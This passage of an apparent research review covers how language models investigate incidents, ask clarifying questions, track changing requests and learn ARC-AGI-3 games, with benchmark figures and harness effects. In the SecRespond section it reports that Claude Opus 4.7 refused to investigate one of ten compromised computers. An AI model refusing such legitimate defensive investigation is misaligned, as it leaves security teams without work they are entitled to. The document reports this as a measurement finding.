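GPT-5 made nearly half of its correct diagnoses on the shop without collecting all the required evidence. On average, it collected 70% of the required evidence, or 62% counting only facts it found after their prerequisites. When it collected all of it, its diagnosis was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for Qwen3-14B. So Qwen3-14B seems to have more trouble interpreting what it finds, although models may also be more likely to collect all the evidence in easier cases.

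To see whether the answer key was too strict, Wang, Yu and colleagues examined 100 cases in which one of three models gave a correct diagnosis but incomplete evidence. In 73%, the model had stopped at a revealing error message without checking the setting or component behind it. In 22%, it had guessed between causes that the evidence couldn't tell apart. In the remaining 5%, it had found valid evidence that was missing from the key.

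The paper attributes the gap mainly to premature stopping. That description fits the guesses better than the 73%. When the task is only to name the cause, it is reasonable to stop at an error message that nearly settles it, although an engineer repairing the fault needs to know which setting is wrong. The models also choose from a supplied list of components and fault types, which makes it easier to guess well. In one case, a model saw a response time rise from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code, one of the listed faults, without opening the code.

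How thoroughly a model investigates also depends on the harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools. With a simple loop of reasoning and queries, GLM-5.1 gathered complete evidence in 38% of TrainTicket cases and diagnosed 55% correctly. In the coding harness Codex, with the same limit of 50 tool calls, it gathered complete evidence in 81% and diagnosed 67% correctly, making about 17 queries per case instead of 10. But more queries don't always help. Qwen3-8B averaged almost 16 steps on the shop, but 45% of its queries repeated earlier ones.

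### Investigating a compromised computer

Security teams face a similar problem after an intrusion, except that someone may have hidden the evidence on purpose. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models read-only disk snapshots of ten compromised computers, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30 to 40% of the intruder's actions could trigger alerts, so a model that only follows up the alerts will miss much of what happened.

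Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average detection score, 79.0%, but this covers only nine of the ten computers because it refused to investigate the other one. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.2% across all ten. Across models, detection averaged 75.4% for malicious files, processes and network connections, and 58.8% for the hidden changes that let an intruder keep access.

Each finding can receive up to three points, one each for discovering the problem, giving sufficient evidence and identifying its cause. The main results combine these points, so a model that finds many problems but documents them poorly can score the same as one that finds fewer but documents them well. The results also don't report calibration separately, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration is one of eight items in a broader quality category, where the best detection score was 75.5%.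 Testers could measure it directly by asking for a probability with each finding.

A general investigation procedure, written by security experts without details of the test cases, raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection of hidden access from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one computer. The researchers suspect that the model stopped looking after going through the procedure's categories.

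### OpenRCA and ITBench

In OpenRCA, an AI system receives about two gigabytes of raw data covering half an hour of a failing system's operation, and must identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) extracted the unusual readings in advance so that every version of their GPT-5.2 system started from the same evidence. On one group of 78 cases, the basic version solved 11. It solved 28 (36%) when given rules drawn from its failures on a closely related system, and 15 when given rules written only from the lists of possible faults and available measurements.

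The basic version followed a five-step reasoning procedure. It solved 22 cases when the whole procedure was removed. When only the instruction that favoured the earliest anomaly was removed, it solved eight more cases than with the full procedure. These gains could be due to chance, but they fit the warning about recent changes, since the first thing to look abnormal isn't necessarily the cause.

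According to Gopal and Krishnan, the best earlier published results came from RCAFlow, which solved between 34% and 47% of cases on OpenRCA's three datasets, but only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%. These scores come from different setups, so they don't form a ranking. OpenRCA 2.0 adds labels for the path from cause to symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that OpenRCA 2.0, like Cloud-OpsBench, found many correct answers without supporting evidence.

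ITBench is IBM's benchmark of IT operations tasks. The version on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page uses offline snapshots, and the model names the components responsible for a failure. Every frontier model scored below 50% when the benchmark launched in May, according to Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). The news site tokenfeed gives launch scores of 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, 46% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini averaged 83 turns per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 31. These scores are six months old and probably understate what the newest models can do.

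Tests on running systems add distractions that a snapshot may lack. In *SREGym* (2026), agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of failures in such tests. Unrelated noise misled them, and in several cases they dismissed evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit the noise they were pursuing.

### Keeping hindsight out

A test built from past incidents can give away the answer. Ghosh and colleagues point out that reports written after an outage often mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later. The code may already contain the fix, too.

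*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a November study of 12 software failures in driverless mining trucks. The researchers restored the code repository to its state just before each fix and withheld all later history, so the AI could not see the fix. A team of AI analysts named the faulty file among its top three explanations in ten cases, and a single agent using the same model did so in eight. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance.

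Freezing the code doesn't remove a misleading theory that was there from the start. In one incident, a truck stopped at a dangerous edge and sometimes drove onto it. A brief burst of speed had switched off the search for impassable ground, but the person who reported the fault blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory. In the team, only one analyst saw the reporter's theory, and another found the real cause. But in a different incident, only the analyst who saw the theory found the right explanation, so deleting such theories would also lose information.

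Hindsight can affect the scoring too. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the correct cause and asked it to trace the supporting evidence, to check whether their system had missed anything usable. They acknowledge that a model given the answer can build a convincing chain from evidence that wouldn't have identified that cause beforehand. The psychiatrists who marked stopping points after reading whole notes faced the same problem.

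### Shortcuts to the right component

If one component causes most of the failures in a benchmark, a program that always names that component will score well without investigating. Testers should report that program's score next to the models' scores. They should also report results for each system separately. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, found that choosing a method by its results on other systems picked the worse method on up to five of 11 subsystems, losing up to 24.8 percentage points.

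Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, looked for shortcuts in their own system on 19 ITBench cases. The system scored 0.947 out of 1 for naming the root cause when the prompt contained hints about particular kinds of fault. Without the hints it scored 0.696, barely above the 0.684 that an earlier version scored with such hints. The remaining gain was concentrated in cases where the labelled cause was the tool that had injected the fault, which was visible in the evidence but would not be present in a real outage. In Cloud-OpsBench's hardest TrainTicket cases, the injection leaves no explicit clue, which may be one reason models did so badly on them.

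### The missing full-information score

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison with full information. It tested six open models on two systems. In one version of the task, a single prompt supplied all the alerts and a complete map of the system. In another, the model received the same alerts but had to explore the map with tools. On one system, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the right cause among its top three answers in 36% of cases with the complete map and 35% with tools. On the other system, the figures were 7% and 9%.

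Both versions supplied every alert at the start and only the map arrived in steps, so this isn't a full-sequential gap. None of the other experiments described here gives the same model the complete evidence at once, so that gap remains unmeasured for incident response. Cloud-OpsBench already has most of what a tester would need to measure it. It lists the stored replies that establish each cause. A tester could put those replies in one prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, and compare the model's result with the one from its own investigation.

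The gap might even be negative. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts about calls between services, accuracy often rose, by up to seven percentage points, apparently because these alerts distracted the models. A model that investigates selectively might avoid such distractions, provided it doesn't fixate on the wrong cause. In the same experiments, models were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be right when their reasoning showed anchoring or they failed to revise a contradicted claim.

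## Agentic tasks whose goals or rules emerge during the work

An engineer investigating an outage knows from the start that the goal is to find the cause. An agent often knows less when it begins, and how it should respond depends on what it doesn't know. A client who wants an app may forget to mention that it has to work offline, or may change their mind about its purpose halfway through. An agent may also have to operate unfamiliar software without a manual.

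| What the agent doesn't know | Where it can find out | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement the user left out | The user, if asked | Ask, or state an assumption |
| A requirement the user will change | The user's later messages | Drop the old version and keep everything else |
| The rules of the environment | The results of its own actions | Experiment |

### Requests with something missing

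*ClarEval* (2026) creates incomplete coding requests by rewriting clear ones. One original asks for the sum of all even numbers in a list, and the rewritten version asks only for a function to "process" the list, which any programmer would ask about. Another original asks for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string, and the rewritten version asks for a palindrome "using" the string. An agent can write working code for this second request without noticing that anything is missing. Given "abc", the code might return "abccba" when the user wanted "abcba".

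ClarEval instructs agents in its prompt to ask questions if a request is ambiguous or lacks critical details, so its scores probably overstate how often agents would ask without that instruction.

How much an agent gains from asking for missing information depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates this gain from agents' results when they are given the full request. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, the estimated success rate rose by 15.3 percentage points. When a constraint was missing or ambiguous, estimated task completion rose by only 1.2 points, but compliance with constraints rose by 4.5. An agent that doesn't know about a constraint can still finish the task, so a test that measures only task completion will miss most of the harm.

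How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Request rates had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across harnesses and 3.9 across models.

A test of whether an agent knows when to ask for clarification is better if it includes clear instructions, where asking is the wrong choice, as well as vague ones. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for teaching agents when to ask. Its agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, but an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100% on that measure. Across vague and clear instructions together, the CLEAT agent chose correctly 83.95% of the time. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially on this second measure.

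*CONTRA* (2026) filters out unnecessary questions by applying the principle from the earlier scan example, that evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. Before asking a question, the system writes and runs programs for the answers the user might give. If the programs all behave the same way, the question is unnecessary. With agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method identified the necessary questions more accurately than the comparison methods.

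An agent's question doesn't help if the user can't answer it, even when the answer matters. Someone who reports a bug knows what they saw on the screen but may not know which part of the code produced it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies 700 incomplete software tasks, therefore judges questions both by how much the answer would help and by whether a typical user would know it. It also warns that extra questions can bring irrelevant information into the conversation and cancel out what the agent gained.

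An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, into three categories: stating an assumption, asking a question, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption is often a good choice for a report, because the user gets something to read and can see what to correct.

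Guessing is riskier when an agent builds a whole software project. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that a missing requirement can affect the project's architecture, public interfaces and tests, whereas in earlier benchmarks it usually affected one function or one repair. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 such projects. Each agent first questions a simulated client. It then gets one score for its answers to questions about the requirements and another for whether its software passes every acceptance test. The separate scores distinguish an agent that never learned of a requirement from one that learned of it but failed to implement it. One weakness is that GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, the supervisor and the judge, and is also one of the models under test.

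### Building a conversation backwards

Users also change requirements they have already stated. Tack, Laban and Neville studied this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026). They took an existing benchmark task, made it the end of a conversation, and invented a plausible history leading up to it.

Suppose the original task is to find a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. The researchers can work backwards in three ways:

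- **Reveal:** the user leaves out "vegan" at first and mentions it later.
- **Revision:** the user first says "New York" and later corrects it to "Brooklyn".
- **Switch:** the user begins with a related task, such as finding out where an appointment is, and then moves on to the restaurant.

After the last message, the user wants what the original task asked for, so the original answer key still applies. GPT 5.1 writes the invented details and earlier tasks, then checks that they don't change the final answer.

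An ideal reasoner would therefore show no gap between the two versions. But it would have to handle these messages differently from medical findings, because a new finding adds to the earlier ones, while a correction cancels one earlier message and leaves the rest in force.

In the main experiment, each conversation contains two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, first from the original request and then from the conversation.

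| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
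| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The arithmetic result is the firmest because GPT 5.5 went from solving 198 of the 200 problems to solving 161, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Every model solves these school problems almost perfectly when it gets them in one message.

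### Zeros and small samples

The coding tasks come from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each repair. Three models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on them in conversation. GPT 5.1 had solved 72% of the same tasks from the original request, so it is unlikely to have misunderstood the user every time.

A limit in the harness is the more likely explanation. An agent could make 100 tool calls per user message, and the next message arrived only when the agent submitted its work. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files. GPT 5.1 still solved 50% of the tasks in conversations with only reveals and 62% in those with only revisions. Its score fell to zero when conversations included switches, which add invented tasks before the real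 one. An agent that uses up its calls on an invented task may never produce a repair for the real one.

The budget also differed between models. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 got 200 calls per message because they hit the limit more often, and they scored 72% and 76%. A user would still be unhappy with an agent that stalls, but the zeros don't measure how well those models follow a changing request. Giving every model 200 calls would be a simple way to measure that.

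The smaller coding differences are hard to interpret because there were only 50 tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points. GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a net loss of three tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 86% to 84% is a net loss of one. Even if only three of GPT 5.5's results changed, all for the worse, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, assuming either direction was equally likely. A model would have to lose at least six tasks, or 12 points, for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Apart from the models that scored zero, only GPT 5.2 and the two Kimi models lost that many.

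A sample of 50 can therefore reveal a large drop, but it can't rank GPT 5.5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together, the results still suggest some loss, since five of the six agents with scores above zero solved fewer tasks in conversation and none solved more.

### Losing track of the request

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are GPT 5.5's scores in percent.

| Conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
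|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Conversations with only reveals resemble the sharded ones, where the goal stays fixed. In the reveal-only conversations, GPT 5.5 lost three points on arithmetic and four on database queries, much less than the models in the original sharding experiment. GPT 5.5 is newer than those models and received the facts in fewer messages, and the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the smaller drop.

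Switches lowered scores the most in arithmetic and database queries. The paper concludes that they are consistently the hardest change, but in web research, reveals lowered GPT 5.5's score by 19 points and switches by only three. GPT 5.5 also scored higher in web research with all six changes than with reveals alone, which would be surprising if each change simply added difficulty. With 100 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

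To test whether models tracked the user's current request, the researchers had GPT 5.1 describe the request after each message in the arithmetic conversations. Its descriptions were right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Its accuracy on the problems was 87% after two switches, so it misidentified the request often enough to account for the whole loss in accuracy.

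Restating the full request in every message raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries after switches from 65% to 75%, which recovered two thirds of the loss. More reasoning made little difference to GPT 5.1, which scored 83% on the arithmetic conversations without it and 82% with it.

Some of the confusion may come from the messages. In one example, the user writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The model has to connect "them" to female customers born before 1950 in a particular district. A careful assistant might check this with the user, but the researchers fix the content of every message in advance, so the user can't answer a question. People could read the same conversations and say what the user wants, which would show how many of the conversations are ambiguous.

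### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a benchmark of 135 turn-based puzzle games, each with several levels. The model is not told the rules or the goal. At every step, it sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses an action. To make progress, it has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning.

The score also reflects how efficiently a model learns. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that median. People can solve all the games, but few would get a perfect score. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored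 48% on the public games.

Early models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory. In one game, it completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. That success made the theory look right, so the model kept it in the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often described the correct idea without ever committing to it. In one game, it kept comparing what it saw to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

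### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history into a summary.

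The scores below come from three ARC Prize sources, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, and from Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The launch score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5 | – |
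| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

ARC Prize's list omits the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it must be the adapter, since its score on the standard harness is lower. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter, so which model ranks first depends on the harness.

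### What the harness was hiding

OpenAI began looking into the harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzle games. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

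Restarting a sharded conversation could rescue a failed attempt because it removed the model's mistakes. In these tasks, the deleted text also contained what the model had learned. Losing that text may also partly explain why GPT-5.5 drifted between theories, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move is likely to keep returning to ideas it has already tested.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that more than hidden reasoning is worth keeping. Depending on how much it reasoned, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. That setting should have left little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the history.

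A harness can also organise the investigation itself. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method. It got a second try, with more reasoning, at any game where it scored below 80, and the better result counted. This raised the overall score somewhat, but can't plausibly explain most of the difference from 13.3%.

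*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that ran on a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and kept files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, so the result doesn't show how much the files contributed.

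According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that official scores should compare models under the same conditions. That is reasonable for testing how well a model selects what to record for its own use, but the adapter better shows what a customer would get from the same model.

### Learning from gradual evidence

These results show that some language models can learn from evidence that arrives in steps. GPT-6.2 Astra started each game without the rules, discovered them by acting, and was at least as efficient as the typical successful player throughout. GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model that scores 100% can't show a full-sequential gap, because knowing the rules in advance couldn't raise its score. For weaker models, ARC Prize could measure the gap by supplying the rules at the start, since it has already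 written a strategy for each public game.

The scores from the spring are also poor evidence of the models' limits at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95.35% on the public games within a month without any change to the model. Scores on the standard harness also rose from under 1% to 81.2%, so better harnesses don't explain the whole rise. Some of that increase may come from training on similar games, which developers could do once the public ones were available, though the official tests use games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

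The games are an unusually good place to learn, however. ARC Prize notes that their goals are closed-ended and their rules deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. One well-chosen experiment can therefore refute a theory, and the model can run it at any time. A patient's symptoms are less reliable, medical tests take time and can do harm, and a client may answer the same question differently the next day. The critic Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he calls the system impressive but says that nobody yet knows how robustly it can model new environments, and expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

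A model that can discover the rules of a game may still lose track of what a person wants. Nobody has published results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the evolving conversations, and the strongest models in that study predate the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Running the newest models on both tests, with the same memory features, would show whether they have also improved at handling requests that change.

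## Why models settle too early, and what reduces it

When a problem arrives in pieces, a model often gives a worse final answer even though it has every fact by then. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each predicts that a different change will help.

| Proposed cause | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | The model guesses before it has the facts | Preventing early guesses |
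| Context pollution | The model's own mistaken messages mislead it later | Deleting those messages |
| Scattered facts | The model overlooks facts from earlier messages | Repeating the facts |
| Intent mismatch | The user leaves the model's wrong assumptions uncorrected | Rewriting the request clearly |
| Training | The model has learned mostly from complete, single-message tasks | Training on conversations |

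Several of these can be true at once, so the most useful experiments remove one cause and measure how much of the drop disappears.

### Patterns in failed conversations

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in their transcripts. In the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, so the researchers could not compare early and late attempts.

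These figures may exaggerate the harm of answering early. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured timing against each conversation's actual length, every conversation whose first attempt succeeded would fall into the last group. MINT controlled the timing by asking the question last, which raised Med42-70B's final accuracy but made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini's. Early answers can therefore lower the final score, but some models recover almost completely.

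Answers also grew longer with each attempt. By the end of a sharded conversation, they were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the complete problem. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model had all the facts at once. This suggests that models patch their earlier attempts instead of starting again.

Each turn of the summary task adds documents that the summary should cite, so the citations show which turns a model draws on. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, but only 8% to documents from the second or third. An even spread would be about 12% per turn. This task involves far more text than the others, so neglect of the middle turns is less likely to explain failures on a five-sentence arithmetic problem.

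Runs with longer replies also tended to score lower. Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each problem by the average length of the model's replies. The runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and those with the longest scored 35.6. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this gap, because the comparison is between runs of the same model on the same problem. But a model may write more because it is already confused. The pattern also reversed in the software-command task, where the runs with the longest replies scored 50.8 and those with the shortest scored 41.5.

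### Deleting the model's own messages

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term context pollution for errors and habits that spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones. In one real conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, then asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model carried over a setting that suited only the UMAP code, causing a bug. It wrote correct code when it could not see its previous reply.

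In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model's earlier replies cause it to fail. They took failed conversations about problems that the model usually solved from a complete prompt, and had GPT-4o identify the cause of each failure. GPT-4o attributed 70 to 90% of the failures to earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last one. These attributions are hard to check from a transcript.

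In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed an agent at the same point in a maze but varied the record of earlier moves, which were either efficient or went back and forth. The agent tended to imitate whichever record it saw.

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest test on sharded problems. They replayed finished conversations with and without the model's earlier replies, kept the user messages the same, and had the model generate the final answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from the paper's main results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which were scored slightly differently.

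| Task | Own replies kept | Own replies deleted | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software commands | 16.8 | 54.5 | 82.2 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| Python code | 74.4 | 79.9 | 84.8 |

Deleting the model's own replies closed more than half of the gap on three tasks and about a fifth of it on database queries, although the gain in Python could be due to chance. Because nothing else changed, these results are direct evidence that the replies lower accuracy.

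The scoring may inflate the gain on software commands. Each of these problems needs several commands, and the scoring counts only those in the last message. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a model may reasonably assume it needn't repeat commands it has already given. Once its earlier replies are removed, it no longer has that reason to leave commands out.

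The same paper tested which parts of a model's replies make its last answer less accurate. The researchers took 111 passages from models' replies in 30 conversations and regenerated the last answer many times with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only two percentage points on average. But 16 passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points in one direction or the other, compared with about nine expected by chance. A few passages therefore cause much of the harm, and most of what a model writes is harmless.

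Pollution also seems milder in ordinary chats than in sharded problems. Huang, Choshen and colleagues had four models continue real conversations with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared the replies. Deleting the model's earlier messages lowered quality modestly. Replacing each one with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. About 36% of users' later messages needed no history, so the earlier replies could only distract the model there.

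### Users who don't object

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame the communication between user and model. When a model makes a wrong assumption in a sharded test, the simulated user supplies the next fact without objecting. The model may take this as approval and build on the assumption. Liu and colleagues also argue that users' messages leave out information about what they want, which a larger model can't recover.

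That second argument doesn't fit the sharded test. By the last turn, the user has revealed every fact, and the CONCAT scores showed that those facts were sufficient. Missing information can explain a wrong early guess, but not a failure to correct it at the end.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the order of the shards also added confusion. They describe the original order as random, although the simulated user in that test chose whichever shard best fitted the conversation. GPT-5.2's average over four tasks still fell from 91.1% with full information to 48.5% with the shards in a logical order. (The paper gives the first average as 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. Its full-information average was about 87% each time, and its sharded average was 50.4% in the original test and 53.6% with the logical order. The order therefore seems to account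 for only a few points of a drop of more than 30.

Liu and colleagues added a mediator, a second model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same problems. Adding it raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory system that just retrieved stored facts raised GPT-4o-mini's average only to 56.5%, so recalling the facts was evidently not the main difficulty.

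Context pollution could explain the mediator's success just as well as intent mismatch, because the mediator is told to use only details the user provided and ignore the AI's responses, and the assistant answers without seeing its own earlier messages. To separate the two explanations, a tester could leave those messages in place and have the user correct each wrong assumption. The conversations with changing requests offer a hint, though the users in them were correcting themselves rather than the model. When those users explicitly revised two details, GPT 5.5 lost only two points on arithmetic.

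### Repeating the facts

If models fail because the facts are scattered, repeating the facts should help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. RECAP ends the conversation with a message that restates every shard. SNOWBALL restates all the earlier shards each time the user adds a new one. The table gives average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
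| FULL | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| SHARDED | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| RECAP | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| SNOWBALL | 65.3 | 61.8 |

RECAP recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, so scattered facts are probably part of the problem. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempt the added message gives the model.

RECAP's last message contains the same facts as the CONCAT prompt, yet GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower with RECAP. The main difference is the conversation before that message, so the conversation itself must have misled the model, as context pollution predicts. The SNOWBALL result also supports this explanation, because its last message contains every fact too and GPT-4o still scored only 65.3.

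SNOWBALL is the more realistic of the two repairs. Software can repeat the known facts at every turn, but it can't time a final summary without knowing which message will be the user's last.

### When deleting messages backfires

Assistant omission means deleting all of a model's earlier replies. It works best when the user's messages contain everything the model needs, as they should in a sharded problem. *Agentic Context Management* tested omission on a complete set of 107 database problems with GPT-5.4 mini. Accuracy was 56.1% with the whole conversation and 69.2% with omission.

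That is still far below the 94.4% that the model scored with the original problem in one prompt. Neither pollution nor scattering easily explains the remaining gap, because putting the user's side of the conversation into a single message gave only 63.6%. The test itself may be part of the cause, since the researchers found transcripts in which the simulated user changed or dropped a detail while rewording a shard. CONCAT can't detect this because it uses the shards before they are reworded. However, an automatic check found no such losses in the 25 hardest database problems, so the cause of the gap is still uncertain.

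Omitting the model's own messages fails completely when those messages hold the evidence. In tau2-bench, an agent helps a customer with a phone fault by running diagnostic tools. Three models attempted 19 of these tasks three times each. They succeeded in 68 to 79% of attempts with the full conversation and in none with omission. The deleted messages contained the results of the diagnostic checks, so the agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness caused a similar problem when it discarded what models had worked out about a game.

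### Rebuilding the request with AC3

A repair for both kinds of task would have to remove the mistakes and keep the evidence. *Agentic Context Management* proposes a method for this called Agentic Conversation Context Curation, or AC3. Before the assistant replies, a second model called the analyzer works through three steps:

1. **Extract the request.** The analyzer reads the user's messages and the task instructions, but none of the assistant's replies, and writes a complete description of what the user now wants. If the user has changed a detail, only the latest version counts.
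2. **Audit the work.** The analyzer compares the whole conversation with that description. It lists what the assistant got right and where it went wrong.
3. **Edit the conversation.** In the version called Reset, the software replaces the conversation with the description, the work that passed the audit and the user's latest message. It does this only if the audit found a problem. A milder version, Augment, leaves the conversation in place and adds the analysis to it.

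Suppose the assistant in the snowball problem has answered "three hours" and the user then mentions the melting. The analyzer would write out the full problem, including the melting rate, and note that the earlier answer left it out. After a Reset, the assistant would solve the full problem without seeing its earlier answer.

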